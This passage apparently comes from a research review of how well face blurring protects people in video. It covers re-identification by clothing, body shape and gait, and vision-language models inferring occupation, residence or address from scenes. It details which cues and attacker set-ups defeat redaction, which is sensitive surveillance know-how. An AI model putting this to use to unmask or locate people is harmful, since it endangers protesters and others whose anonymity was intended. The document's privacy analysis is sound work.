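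Average Rank-1 was 66.69% before blurring, 65.45% with blurred test images and 66.25% after retraining. Average mAP fell from 58.07 to 56.68 with blurred test images and rose to 57.44 after retraining. The drops were statistically significant but tiny. These averages are higher than the detailed results imply, because a plain average of the 30 printed Rank-1 scores before blurring is about 56%, but the drops are almost the same when calculated this way. The table gives plain averages over the six models for each dataset.

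| Dataset | Original | Blurred at test only | Blurred in training and test | Estimated faces found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 85.8% | 85.4% | 85.6% | about 90% |
| DukeMTMC-reID | 76.6% | 75.2% | 76.1% | about 90% |
| CUHK03 | 46.0% | 45.1% | 45.4% | about 98% |
| Airport | 48.6% | 46.5% | 48.1% | about 90% |
| VIPeR | 24.7% | 23.2% | 24.2% | few at the normal setting |

Retraining helped because a network that has learned to use faces performs slightly worse without them, while one trained on blurred images relies more on other cues. For the strongest model, BoT, the largest drop was on the airport images, from 60.3% to 51.7%, and retraining raised it back to 59.2%. An attacker who can retrain the model would therefore lose almost no recognition performance to blurring.

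The last column raises the possibility that missed faces explain the result. It may also overstate the share of faces found, because Dietlmeier and colleagues seem to have divided the number of missed faces by the number of images checked, although many of the images show people from behind, with no face to find.

Even so, missed faces are unlikely to explain much of the accuracy that remained after blurring. If the detector had found only half of the faces, and the missed ones were as useful as the others, complete blurring would have lowered Rank-1 by about 2.5 points instead of 1.24. Scores hardly changed on CUHK03, where the detector found the largest share of faces. Oddly, BoT improved on that dataset when the faces were blurred, but the other five models lost an average of only 1.7 points and regained most of that after retraining. For VIPeR, the researchers added a blurred patch at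 the usual position of the face whenever the detector found nothing.

A more serious limitation is that the faces are small. VIPeR images are 48 pixels wide and 128 high, and the average detected face was about 16 pixels wide. A face that small contains little useful information for a blur to remove. In Oh and colleagues' albums, where people had posed for many of the pictures, blurring heads lowered recognition accuracy by about 7 points within events and 15 across events. Dietlmeier and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence of how much a blur hides in a close-up interview.

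Small faces explain why the scores fell so little, but the remaining scores are just as worrying. BoT still ranked the right person first for 95.0% of blurred Market-1501 queries, and for 94.6% when the team replaced the face with solid black, even though very little facial information was available to it.

### "Safely anonymized"

Dietlmeier and colleagues conclude that blurring faces can leave such datasets "safely anonymized" with little harm to re-identification performance. They suggest this could allow the release of new datasets that privacy concerns had held back.

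The experiment shows that blurred images are still good for training and comparing re-ID models, but it does not show that the images are anonymous. The team did not test whether anyone could name the people in them. The images' usefulness also counts against the claim of anonymity, because it depends on software still being able to pick out the same person repeatedly. Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo (2025), in *Emergent AI Surveillance*, cite the same experiment as evidence that hiding faces gives people minimal protection.

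Under the EDPB's draft criteria, an image would fail No Linkage if software could match it to another picture of the same person held elsewhere, so the assessor would have to consider what an attacker could realistically obtain. Someone in a plain coat who walked past a campus supermarket years ago may not appear in any other photograph from that day, so there may be nothing to match. A conference delegate whose employer posted captioned pictures from the same morning is much easier to name, and blurring faces does not help the publisher find out whether the dataset includes such people.

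Dietlmeier and colleagues argue that restoration software can only invent a plausible face from a strongly blurred one, because the blur destroys the detail. Revelio's later success against heavily blurred portraits weakens this as a general argument, though it probably still holds for faces 16 pixels wide. The argument does not apply to matches based on clothing, such as a coat.

### Repeats with newer models

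Later studies of newer models found similar results. Sedighi Moghaddam, Anvari and colleagues (2024), in *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire*, filmed 1,847 people, mostly with surveillance cameras, at places in Iran including a university, shops and a mosque, and with hand-held cameras at a religious procession in Iraq. Blurring the faces reduced recognition performance only slightly. *ENTIRe-ID* (2024), a dataset of 13,540 people from 37 cameras, reports a difference of 1% to 2% in mAP between blurred and unblurred test images. *Generative Video Anonymization* (November 2026) reported that replacing faces with synthetic ones lowered the mAP of five appearance-based recognisers by less than one point, while a face recogniser's mAP fell from 19.2 to 7.5.

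Sedighi Moghaddam and colleagues also compared the face recogniser ArcFace with CLIP-ReID, a re-ID model that uses the whole figure. They tested both on people whose faces were clearly visible in the query and in at least a tenth of the matching gallery images. CLIP-ReID did better. Combining the two was slightly worse than using CLIP-ReID alone, which the team attributes to low resolution, poor light and faces turned away from the camera.

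Their results also suggest that dressing alike helps protect people from recognition. CLIP-ReID's Rank-1 accuracy was 68.3% for men and 45.6% for women. Training it on equal numbers of men and women left the gap about as wide (69.6% and 44.7%), so a shortage of women in the training data does not explain it. The researchers point to hijab and modest dress, which make women look more alike and cover more of the body.

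Metz and colleagues' results are a partial exception. They suspected that unchanged clothing had made up for the missing faces in Dietlmeier and colleagues' tests, so they used two datasets in which people also changed clothes. When they drew a black box over every face their detector found, accuracy fell for all four of their models on most measures. It fell less for the two stronger models and more on the dataset with the harder images. The models could also match cropped faces to some extent without being trained to. Faces therefore seem to matter more when clothing is unreliable for recognition. The researchers left out a third dataset, of real surveillance images, because their detector found no face in about 97% of them.

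All these scores depend on the attacker having labelled pictures from the same or similar cameras. CLIP-ReID reached 95.2% Rank-1 on Market-1501 after training on other people from that dataset. Without retraining, the same model scored 50.1% on MSMT17, a set of campus images from 15 cameras, and 12.1% on the Iranian and Iraqi images. A shopping centre could train a model on its own archive of camera footage, but a stranger with a single news clip could not easily do the same.

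### A search tool that learned to match people from objects

Police can use instance search software to find a specific object, such as a car or a bag, across hours of surveillance video. The software cuts out each object, computes its embedding and stores it in a searchable index. A force that wanted to avoid tracking people might train the software only on inanimate objects. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether that would stop the software from tracking them.

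In one experiment, researchers made two training sets of about 93,000 images each from YouTube-VIS, a collection of short videos with labelled objects. One set included about 1,800 people and the other had none. The researchers trained the same models on each set and then searched for people.

The model based on CLIP, a widely used image network, scored 88.7 mean average precision (mAP) on people from YouTube-VIS when its training data included people and 86.8 when it did not. These scores are high partly because all the pictures of each person come from one short clip. On surveillance-style images from CUHK03, the model scored 34.7 and 33.8. A random ordering would score well under 1.

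The CLIP network had already seen many people, because its developers originally trained it on pictures from the internet. Even before any further training, it scored 22.9 on CUHK03. For a cleaner test, Nguyen and colleagues trained a network from scratch on objects alone, and it scored 19.6. A network that learns to distinguish one rucksack or animal from another apparently learns enough about colour, pattern and shape to distinguish people too. Nguyen and colleagues call this overlearning, which means that a network acquires abilities it wasn't trained for.

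They also cut the CUHK03 images down to parts of the person. These searches used the CLIP model that had trained on objects:

| Part of the picture | mAP | mAP after the "confusion loss" safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Whole person | 33.8 | 0.6 |
| Upper clothing only | 25.6 | 3.0 |
| Bags only | 18.5 | 4.1 |
| Thin strip across the body | 13.0 | 6.1 |

Images showing only upper clothing, with no head, legs or background, scored about three-quarters as high as images of the whole person. This is the most direct evidence in the group that a jacket or shirt can link pictures by itself. The comparison with bags is rougher because presumably not everyone carried one.

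The safeguard in the last column, confusion loss, reverses ordinary re-ID training by penalising the network for giving similar embeddings to pictures of the same person. It requires training on pictures of people, so the tool can no longer be one trained without them. The other safeguard, index exclusion, uses a detector to keep people out of the index. On YouTube-VIS, index exclusion alone reduced the person score from 86.8 to 4.4, confusion loss alone reduced it to 10.6, and both together reduced it to 1.7. With both, the score for other objects fell from 89.9 to 82.0. On a second collection, with many partly hidden objects, it fell further, from 63.5 to 51.5.

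Confusion loss protected less well against searches using part of a person than against those using the whole person. A search using the thin strip scored ten times as high as one using the whole person, though all the scores were far below those of the unprotected model. Nguyen and colleagues did not report how well the two safeguards together handle partial pictures. Index exclusion also depends on the detector. If it misses people from a particular group more often, more of them stay in the index, and the researchers warn that detectors for related tasks have shown such biases.

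Both safeguards work only if the tool's operator chooses to use them. They could help a police force keep a search for objects from becoming a search for people, but they don't protect someone in a blurred video from an attacker who runs an ordinary model.

Nguyen and colleagues think EU law probably does not treat such a tool as biometric identification, because clothes and bags are neither stable nor unique to one person. They add that pictures of people are still personal data, so data-protection duties apply once somebody uses the tool on footage of people.

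### Clues that fit into words

People can't read an embedding, so an editor can't learn from a high Rank-1 score which details identified the person. Aufschläger and colleagues built a system called cRID to find clues that people can read. A vision-language model, which takes in images and outputs text, describes each pedestrian as a small network of objects and attributes, such as a black backpack, a blue shirt or short black hair. A second model turns the words and their connections into an embedding, which the system compares in the usual way.

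Using only these descriptions, cRID ranked the right person first for 31.8% of Market-1501 queries, far above chance, and in the top five for 53.6%. An ordinary image network scored 94.3%, so a model that puts a person's appearance into words loses most of the information a computer uses. On CUHK03, where the pictures are blurrier and more cluttered, the descriptions alone scored 11.5%. The researchers did not hide the faces in these images, but hiding them would not affect a description such as "blue shirt".

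The descriptions held up relatively well in one test with unfamiliar cameras. When the team trained on Market-1501 and tested on CUHK03, descriptions alone scored 12.4%, ahead of every image-only network (5.6% to 9.9%) and every combination of images and words (6.9% to 10.7%). A description such as "black backpack" presumably means much the same in any camera's footage, while shades and textures change. When the team trained on CUHK03 and tested on Market-1501, the image networks did much better, scoring up to 57.5% against 25.9% for descriptions. All the scores in the first test were low, and a 2.5-point lead over the best image-only network in one pairing of datasets is weak evidence for a general rule.

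A clue described in words is easier for people to use than an embedding. A witness can remember it, a colleague can recognise it in a post, and anyone can type it into a search box. For the same reason, Aufschläger and colleagues suggest that publishers could use the descriptions to decide what to redact besides the face. They also tried to calculate which clues mattered most in each match, but their method gave all of them nearly equal scores, so an editor couldn't use the scores to decide what to cover first.

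## Body shape and gait when clothing has changed

The heron jacket can link two clips only if the woman wears it in both. Suppose a camera films her again in a grey raincoat three weeks after the march, and an editor blurs her face in that clip too. Anyone trying to link the clips must then rely on her build, posture, hair and walk, and perhaps her shoes.

Researchers call the task of matching people across outfits clothes-changing re-ID. Most tests of it leave the face visible, which makes them easier than matching people whose faces are blurred. The two most widely used datasets are PRCC and LTCC. PRCC has 33,698 images of 221 people, each in two outfits. Two cameras filmed people in one outfit, and a third filmed them in the other on a different day. LTCC has about 17,000 images of 152 people, who wore between 2 and 14 outfits each. A random guess among the 71 people in PRCC's test set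 would be right about 1.4% of the time.

Recognisers are much less accurate when people change their clothes. Gu, Chang and colleagues (2022) introduced a model called CAL in *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification with RGB Modality Only*. Its Rank-1 accuracy on the PRCC dataset was 100% when people kept the same clothes and 55.2% when they changed.

### Training a model to ignore clothing

To reduce a re-ID network's reliance on clothes, CAL adds a second network trained to recognise each outfit. CAL rewards the main network when the second one confuses a person's outfits with each other, but not with anybody else's. When Gu and colleagues instead rewarded the main network for every mistake the second one made, Rank-1 on PRCC with changed clothes was 19.3%, compared with 45.6% for a network with no clothing training. This method fails because recognising an outfit also means recognising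 its owner, so the main network is penalised for identifying people.

That method needs labels for who wore what. In *Colors See Colors Ignore*, Pathak and Rawat replace these labels with colour, which software can measure automatically. Their model, CSCI, produces two embeddings for each picture. They train one to identify the person and the other to predict how much of each colour the picture contains. A penalty that grows as the two embeddings point in more similar directions pushes colour information out of the identity embedding. The model also keeps the two from exchanging information directly while it processes the picture. Searches use only the identity embedding. The method raised Rank-1 from 61.6% to 66.2% on PRCC and from 44.9% to 47.8% on LTCC. Adding grey pictures to the training, a cruder treatment of colour, lowered the LTCC score to 38.3%.

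Language offers another way to tell a model what to ignore. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Instance-Adaptive Low-Rank Orthogonal Subspaces for Clothes-Changing Person Re-Identification*, had GPT-4o describe the clothing in each training picture, and converted the descriptions into embeddings. They then found the 16 directions that best capture how the descriptions differ, and a further network adjusts these directions to suit each picture. The part of a picture's embedding that lies along them is its clothing part, and training reduces

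penalty = (length of clothing part ÷ length of whole embedding)²

For example, if an embedding is (3, 4) and the first number represents clothing, its length is 5 and the penalty is (3/5)² = 0.36. If training changes the embedding to (1.4, 4.8), the length is still 5 but the penalty falls to about 0.08. Adding the penalty raised Rank-1 accuracy from 70.6% to 74.4% on PRCC and from 52.2% to 56.1% on LTCC.

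Other teams change the examples the network learns from. Nir, Strugo and Shamir (2026), in *MINER*, favour pairs that show the same person in outfits that look as different as possible, along with strangers who look alike. Some earlier models used body shape explicitly, but it helped only a little. *Long-Term Cloth-Changing Person Re-identification* (2020), which introduced LTCC, reports that shape information from joint positions added about 3 points to Rank-1 when clothes changed and about 1 point in the standard test.

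People who change clothes rarely change everything they are wearing. *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a person from PRCC who changed only their top. The paper's model, TSPL, accepts an instruction saying that the clothes have changed, have not changed or may have changed. When the instruction said they may have changed, the model focused on the trousers. Gu and colleagues noticed that their basic network focused on shoes, which people in the training pictures mostly kept from one outfit to the next. If a protester changes only her jacket, her trousers or shoes may still help identify her.

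### Scores on PRCC and LTCC

The table gives recognition results for people who had changed clothes, all with faces left visible. It includes SapiensID (Kim, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a general recogniser of faces and bodies trained on 4.9 million pictures, mostly of celebrities.

| Model | PRCC Rank-1 | PRCC mAP | LTCC Rank-1 | LTCC mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 55.2% | 55.8 | 40.1% | 18.0 |
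| CSCI | 66.2% | 61.3 | 47.8% | 24.4 |
| TSPL | 68.0% | 60.0 | 53.6% | 27.2 |
| Kim and Kim's model | 74.4% | 70.2 | 56.1% | 30.2 |
| MINER | 74.5% | 70.0 | 60.2% | 34.4 |
| SapiensID | 78.8% | 72.6 | 42.4% | 17.8 |

The low mAP on LTCC means that even when a model ranks one correct picture first, it places many of the other correct pictures far down the list. MINER's LTCC result may also slightly overstate its accuracy, because both versions of MINER use code from an earlier model called DIFFER. The second version, which starts from DIFFER itself, scored 60.9%. Kim and Kim note that DIFFER's basic network scored 54.6% on LTCC even before its main improvements, while similar networks from two other teams scored about 45%. They suspect that a difference in implementation explains the gap.

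SapiensID has the best score on PRCC and nearly the worst on LTCC, although its training data included pictures from both. Training on one dataset also transfers badly to the other, apparently especially from PRCC to LTCC. When Kim and colleagues tested CAL on LTCC, it scored 38.0% after training on LTCC but 6.4% after training on PRCC. On PRCC, it scored 55.7% after training on PRCC and 37.0% after training on LTCC.

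The difference seems to come largely from how well the pictures show people's heads. *Masked Attribute Description Embedding for Cloth-Changing Person Re-identification* (2024) describes LTCC's pictures as dark and PRCC's as bright. *GEFF* (2022) added a face recogniser to models trained on one of these datasets and tested on the other. When people had changed clothes, this raised Rank-1 accuracy by an average of 44.5 points on PRCC but only 6.4 on LTCC.

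### Results with the head hidden

Kim and colleagues tested this more directly by dividing each picture into eight horizontal strips and erasing some of them. When the person is standing, the top strip contains roughly the head.

| What SapiensID could see | PRCC Rank-1 | LTCC Rank-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 78.8% | 42.4% |
| Top strip only | 78.0% | 5.1% |
| Everything except the top strip | 29.1% | 35.5% |
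| Everything except the top two strips | 24.5% | 16.1% |
| Nothing | 12.5% | 2.3% |

On PRCC, the top strip alone gave almost as high a score as the whole picture, so a high score on that dataset mostly shows that a model can recognise heads. On LTCC, the model needed the rest of the body. Removing the top strip lowered its score by only 7 points, but also removing the strip below, which may contain the chin and shoulders, lowered it by another 19.

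The last row is odd, because a model given a blank picture should be right about 1.4% of the time on PRCC. SapiensID uses a separate program to find the joints, and the joint positions may have come from the original pictures. If so, the model had some information about posture even when the picture was blank, and the other PRCC scores for erased pictures somewhat overstate how well it can identify people from the visible strips alone.

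Gu and colleagues ran a simpler test on PRCC. They cropped the top two-sevenths of each test picture, which removes the head, and the bottom seventh, which removes the feet. CAL's Rank-1 shows how the loss of the head combines with a change of clothes:

| Clothes | Whole picture | Head and feet removed |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 100% | 95.9% |
| Changed | 55.2% | 24.5% |

Hiding the head barely changes the score when people wear the same clothes. When they have changed clothes, hiding the head more than halves the score, to 24.5%, which is still about 17 times the chance rate. An attacker could probably do better, because Gu and colleagues tested the model on pictures with the head cropped out without retraining it on such pictures.

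Face-only redaction hides less than these crops because it usually leaves the hair and the outline of the head visible. *MSP-ReID* (2026) warns that models built to recognise people across changes of clothing can use hairstyle as a shortcut, and it trains its model on images of the same person with different hair to discourage this. In a clothes-changing test, *Semantic-guided Pixel Sampling for Cloth-Changing Person Re-identification* (2021) reached 36.8% Rank-1 accuracy using only images of heads, more than a face-based method achieved.

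The black-box test by Metz and colleagues is closer to ordinary face redaction, because it covered only the faces a detector found. For BIDDS, one of their stronger models, covering faces in PRCC lowered mAP but none of the other measures. Across the models, Rank-1 fell more than Rank-20, the share of queries with the right person in the top 20. Hiding the face therefore hinders picking out one person more than it hinders drawing up a shortlist.

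Overhead cameras don't show faces. In a 2026 contest using such cameras, MINER ranked the correct person first in 99.8% of searches with colour images and 97.2% with depth images, which record distance instead of colour. But nobody changed clothes, so the shape of a person's coat could help identify them in the depth images, as well as the shape of their body.

### How gait becomes a signature

Video also shows how a person moves. Many gait recognisers begin by turning each frame into a white silhouette of the walker on a black background. The software scales the silhouettes to the same height, and a network converts each one into a list of numbers. The network then combines the lists from the whole clip into a single embedding, for example by keeping the largest value in each position. The software can compare this embedding with those of other clips.

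Other recognisers use a pose estimator to locate the hips, knees, ankles and other joints in each frame, and a network then learns how those joints move during a stride. Joint positions leave out the outline of a coat or hairstyle, which a silhouette keeps, but small errors in locating the joints can distort the measured gait. Neither approach needs the face or the colours of the clothes, so an editor who replaces someone's whole appearance but copies their movements may leave the gait intact.

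Gu and colleagues tested gait recognisers on CCVID, a dataset they made from existing gait recordings of 226 people, each in two to five outfits. On the test set of 151 people, GaitSet, which uses silhouettes, had a Rank-1 accuracy of 81.9% when correct matches could show the same outfit and 71.0% when the outfit always differed. CAL, which uses colour video, scored 82.6% and 81.7% in the same two conditions.

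CAL's advantage may come partly from faces, since *GEFF* notes that every CCVID image shows a clear face. GaitSet could not have used facial features this way, so its 71.0% is much better evidence that a person can be linked across a change of clothes when their face is hidden. *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification Based On Skeleton Dynamics* (2025) also reports state-of-the-art results on CCVID using only skeleton joints.

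Neither result shows that people can be recognised by gait weeks later on a busy street. Most frames in the original recordings contain one person, and only 12 people appear in recordings from both 2017 and 2018. For most of the others, hair, weight and filming conditions probably changed little between clips.

Recognising people is harder in footage with more varied views, distances and lighting, such as MEVID, a video dataset of 158 people. Pathak and Rawat report that, in tests where clothes could stay the same, CAL's Rank-1 accuracy was 82.6% on CCVID and 52.5% on MEVID. The video version of CSCI scored 91.7% and 79.1% on the same datasets. These models use the whole colour picture, so the figures do not measure gait alone. Silhouette-based recognition is affected by the same conditions and also requires separating each person's outline cleanly from a crowd.

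A person's signature also varies from one walk to another:

- **View.** From the side, a camera sees the length of the stride and the swing of the arms. From the front, it sees much less of either, so the same walk can produce different signatures.
- **Shoes.** High heels tend to shorten the stride, and heavy boots change how the foot lifts and lands.
- **Load.** A rucksack alters the silhouette and may make the wearer lean forward. A bag carried in one hand restricts that arm.
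- **Speed.** Someone in a hurry takes quicker and usually longer steps, and running is a different movement altogether.

Laboratory recordings can change clothing, shoes or carried items one at a time, but in street footage they often change together. CCVID labels shoes and carried items, but Gu and colleagues' main results combine all outfit changes, so they do not show how much each item matters.

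### Long distances and different activities

The US intelligence research agency IARPA funds BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range). The programme's images include people filmed from up to a kilometre away and from steep angles, where the face may be too small or blurred to use. In *Not All Starting Points Are Equal*, Metz, Hill and O'Toole (2025) further trained large general-purpose image networks on pictures of people, including BRIAR's. Adding the similarity scores of four such networks gave a Rank-1 of 69.5% on a BRIAR test set, and the right person was in the top 20 for 93.9% of queries. Swin-BIDDS, a specialised model from *Unconstrained Body Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025), had a Rank-1 of 50.6% on the same test. The researchers did not hide faces, so the networks could use any that were clear enough.

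The same combination of networks scored 98.1% on DeepChange, a set of street surveillance images in which a detector had found almost no faces. But a correct match in DeepChange can show the person in the same clothes, and MINER scored only 66.8% on it. The large gap suggests the two teams scored their tests differently, so neither figure is a reliable measure of how well people can be recognised without their faces.

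Kim and colleagues matched drone video to close-up photographs of faces, which is closer to identifying someone by name if the photographs carry names. SapiensID's Rank-1 accuracy was 31.6% using only the face in the video and 39.2% using the whole body. With ordinary surveillance video, the face alone did better, at 75.8% against 72.6% for the whole body. Including the body therefore helped with the drone video, where faces were harder to see, but the test did not include redacted video.

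Cameras also record people doing things other than walking. In *DisenQ*, Azad and Rawat tested whether a model could recognise people across videos showing them doing different everyday actions, such as tearing up paper. During training, a vision-language model described each person's build, movement and clothing separately, and the recognition model learned to keep the three apart. It compares videos by build and movement, giving more weight to whichever seems more informative.

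| Dataset | People | Rank-1, same activity | Rank-1, different activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTU RGB-AB | 106 | 82.2% | 80.9% |
| PKU MMD-AB | 66 | 89.2% | 84.1% |
| Charades-AB | 267 | 49.9% | 48.4% |

Recognition scores fell by only 1 to 5 points when the activity changed, so recognition does not depend on seeing the person walk. However, the model used full-colour video and could have recognised people by their faces.

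### Large populations and short lists of candidates

Many people have a similar height, build and walk, so these traits are weak identifiers in a large population. A stricter similarity threshold causes fewer false matches but misses more true ones. As a rough indication from the BRIAR results, Metz, Hill and O'Toole's combined networks accepted 39.1% of true matches at a threshold that wrongly accepted one comparison in 10,000.

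In a city of a million people, that threshold would produce about 100 false matches. Even if the woman from the march were in the database, the software would have only a 39% chance of matching her, and any given match would have about a 1 in 250 chance of being her.

A searcher who already knows that she is one of 20 people on a hospital ward can use a looser threshold. In the same test, a looser threshold accepted 63.7% of true matches and one in 1,000 false matches. The 19 other people would produce a false match only about 2% of the time, so about 97% of matches would be correct. If hiding her face halved the chance of accepting her, the software would miss her more often, but about 94% of matches would still be correct.

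This example assumes that her colleagues look no more alike than the people in the test. If most of them are women about her age, the error rate would be higher. Metz and colleagues found that a simple classifier could read a person's gender from body embeddings, so the software probably tells strangers apart partly by gender, which might not vary much among a ward's staff.

The evidence for linking the two clips by body and gait alone is therefore much weaker than for linking them by the jacket. With changed clothes and no head, CAL was wrong about three times in four among 71 people. GaitSet did far better, but on clear recordings made mostly within a single year. A stranger searching a city's cameras would probably fail. An employer who knows the names of everyone on a small team, and has footage of each of them walking down the same corridor, has a much better chance.

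## What vision-language models infer from the scene

An employer already has a short list of people to compare with a clip. Someone without a list may be able to build one from the rest of the frame, because a placard, a lanyard or a row of shops can show what a person does or where they live. This kind of attribute inference used to take a patient human investigator, but a vision-language model (VLM) can now attempt it in seconds.

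### Rooms without people

Vision-language models can often infer the kind of place from a single object. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, cut objects out of photographs of eight kinds of place, including kitchens, forests and coasts. They put each object on a plain grey background and asked two models which kind of place it came from. The models were right for 58.6% and 53.4% of the objects, compared with 12.5% for guessing. With the whole photograph, they were right at least 96% of the time. Objects that rarely appear in other kinds of place helped most, so a model may still recognise a blurred kitchen if the cooker is left visible.

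Early work on inferring facts about people used pictures that mostly had nobody in them. For *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (2024), Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues collected images posted on Reddit under pseudonyms and labelled them with facts such as the poster's age, income and home location. In one example, GPT-4V recognised the Green Bay Packers' logo on a dormitory room wall and inferred that the occupant probably came from Wisconsin.

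GPT-4V was the most accurate of the seven VLMs tested. It got 77.6% of the 554 labels right, and 76.4% of the labels for images that showed no part of a person. It was most accurate for sex (94.5%) and least accurate for income (46.3%). Its score for home location was 87.0%, but this includes answers that gave only the right country, and 58.4% were as precise as the label.

A random photograph would reveal much less. The researchers labelled only facts they could work out from the image themselves, with unlimited time and web searches, and they dropped labels that the poster's recent comments contradicted. The 77.6% is therefore how often GPT-4V matched a careful investigator on images that an investigator could solve. The difference in cost probably matters more. Labelling took the researchers about 40 hours, worth roughly $1,400, while GPT-4V took five minutes and cost $12.

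### Seven attributes from 508 videos

In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on video. The team, led from Tsinghua University in Beijing, collected 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had already published on platforms such as Bilibili and TikTok. Half were shorter than 26 seconds. Software detected people in 79.5% of all the videos.

The researchers tested whether seven vision-language models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba could infer seven facts about the person who made each video: gender, age band, education, marital status, monthly income, place of residence and occupation (chosen from a list of 22). Depending on the test, a model received the whole video, 15 frames or one frame at a time, always without sound. The researchers told the models to answer "unknown" when there was too little evidence.

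Sixty people, averaging 23 years old, judged ten videos each. They could also answer "unknown", but did so only for place of residence. Six people judged each video shown, which implies that they covered only about 100 of the 508 videos. The humans and the models were therefore not tested on quite the same set of videos.

Two features of the design limit what it can show about redacted footage. First, the faces were unblurred, so the models could use them. Second, the target was the video's creator, who in many cases was holding the camera, whereas a viewer of a news report usually wants to know about the people on screen. About a quarter of the videos were in the first person.

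### Counting the videos a model skipped

Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that VLMs have a superhuman ability to infer private attributes. Their most striking figure is for occupation, where gpt-4o-mini scored 76.86% and the human judges 29.88%. But gpt-4o-mini declined to answer in 96.50% of cases, and its score covers only the rest, so it was right in about 2.7% of all cases (0.7686 × 0.035). The study's main results table gives different figures for the same model working from single frames, with 45.00% accuracy and 84.71% abstention, which means it was right in about 6.9% of all cases.

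Models that answered more often came much closer to the humans. Qwen-VL-Plus gave an occupation for 91.69% of the videos and was right for 34.77% of those, or 31.9% of all videos. The table below applies the same calculation to every attribute and shows the model and input that were right for the largest share of all videos.

| Attribute | Humans, share of all judgements right | Best model, share of all videos right | Model | Its accuracy when it answered | Its abstention rate |
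|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 67.1% | 61.8% | Qwen-VL-Max | 79.2% | 22.0% |
| Age | 55.7% | 48.0% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8% | 34.2% |
| Education | 38.0% | 40.8% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.2% | 28.7% |
| Marital status | 47.6% | 25.0% | Qwen-VL-Max | 56.3% | 55.6% |
| Income | 22.8% | 25.0% | Qwen-VL-Plus | 26.3% | 4.8% |
| Residence | 20.9% | 27.7% | Qwen-VL-Max | 37.3% | 25.7% |
| Occupation | 29.9% | 31.9% | Qwen-VL-Plus | 34.8% | 8.3% |

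By this measure, the humans did better on gender, age and marital status, and the models had a clear lead only on place of residence. The comparison favours the models because it uses the best of many set-ups for each attribute, picked after the results were known. It also favours the humans, because they guessed when unsure and some of their guesses were right, while an "unknown" always counts as a miss. The fairest test would compare the two only on videos where a model gave an answer other than "unknown", but the team did not report human accuracy on those.

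The human judges were also a weak baseline. About 52% of the creators were single, so answering "single" every time would have beaten the judges on marital status.

Still, a model that usually answers "unknown" can be useful to an attacker with a lot of footage. At its headline rates, gpt-4o-mini would name an occupation for 35,000 of a million videos and be right about 27,000 of them. The risk would be small for the average creator but serious for the people in that 3.5%. The "unknown" answers also help the attacker tell which of the other answers to rely on, which matters under the EDPB's draft guidelines.

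The models' stated confidence was a less dependable guide to accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's more confident answers were more often right when it worked from sampled frames, but Qwen2.5-VL-72B was more often wrong about occupation when its stated confidence was higher.

### Frame order, hidden objects and companions

Video shows what people do, who they are with and what surrounds them. In one case, a model inferred that the creator was an engineer because the video moved steadily from one part of a shopping mall's air-conditioning system to the next. In another, it inferred that the creator was single because no partner or relative appeared.

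To find out how much the models relied on such sequences, the team shuffled the frames and ran Qwen2.5-VL-72B again. Accuracy fell from 72.0% to 61.1% on marital status and from 42.9% to 39.1% on occupation, but rose on income. The team marked neither drop as statistically significant. In the main test this model declined to give a marital status for about nine videos in ten, so the larger drop may come from a few dozen answers. Across attributes, giving a model the whole video instead of single frames raised average accuracy by only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. These results only weakly support the team's claim that VLMs have moved from recognising objects to reading behaviour.

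The masking experiment is closer to redaction. The researchers used a detector to find every object of one type, obscured them all and asked the model again. Obscuring the people lowered accuracy by 7.2 points for occupation, 5.9 for age and 5.0 for gender, but made no significant difference to the other four attributes. The income result means little, because the model's accuracy was already close to that of a random pick from the six bands. For education and place of residence, the result suggests that most of the information came from the surroundings. Blurring only the face hides less than obscuring the people, so it should lower accuracy even less.

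Other results suggest a larger role for the person on screen. Average accuracy was 12% for videos where people were visible less than a fifth of the time and 39% for those where they were visible the most. The videos may also have differed in other ways, since people who talk to the camera tend to film different things from people who film landscapes.

A VLM's explanations don't reliably show an editor which objects to cover. They matched the effects of masking fairly well for gender but hardly at all for place of residence. When the model used mobile phones to infer where someone lived, the phones accounted for 92.9% of the evidence in its explanations, but its accuracy rose by 8.6 points when the researchers obscured them.

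A person's companions can also be a clue to who they are. In *VeilLens*, Jin, Li and Sun (2026) asked four recent VLMs whether pairs of people in photographs were friends, relatives, couples, colleagues, in a commercial relationship or unconnected. When the researchers anonymised both faces, accuracy fell by over 92%. That leaves an accuracy of at most 8%, which is lower than choosing among the six labels at random would achieve. The models must often have declined to choose a label or defaulted to one that counted as wrong, so the result does not show that the pictures had stopped revealing the relationship.

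### Locating a photograph

Streets contain many clues to location that don't depend on the face. For *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), Luo, Lu and colleagues took 500 photographs with iPhones in six parts of California, including staged selfies and pictures of private homes. They asked 13 models for the address and compared the models' answers with those of 268 people who had little experience of locating photographs but could search the internet. The last column uses California's legal threshold for precise location, 1,850 feet (564 metres), and counts unanswered photographs as misses.

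| | Answered | Median error when answered | Within 564 m, all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert humans | 99.1% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| o3 | 80.8% | 5.5 km | 14.7% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |

GPT-4o had the lowest median error, but only because it answered for so few photographs. Over all the photographs, it did no better than the humans. The top three models were two to three times as likely as the humans to get within 564 metres, even with unanswered photographs counted against them, so the claim that models outperform ordinary people holds for location.

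The researchers identified 102 kinds of clue in the models' explanations. Among the most common were architecture, plants, licence plates, street signs, house numbers, road layout and rubbish bins. In a small test, Luo and colleagues blurred the relevant clues by hand. The average share of photographs that three models placed within 564 metres of the correct location fell from 37% to 11%, though Gemini 2.5 Pro still placed 25%. An editor can blur a street sign without much harm to the picture, but would have to blur most of the street to hide its architecture and trees.

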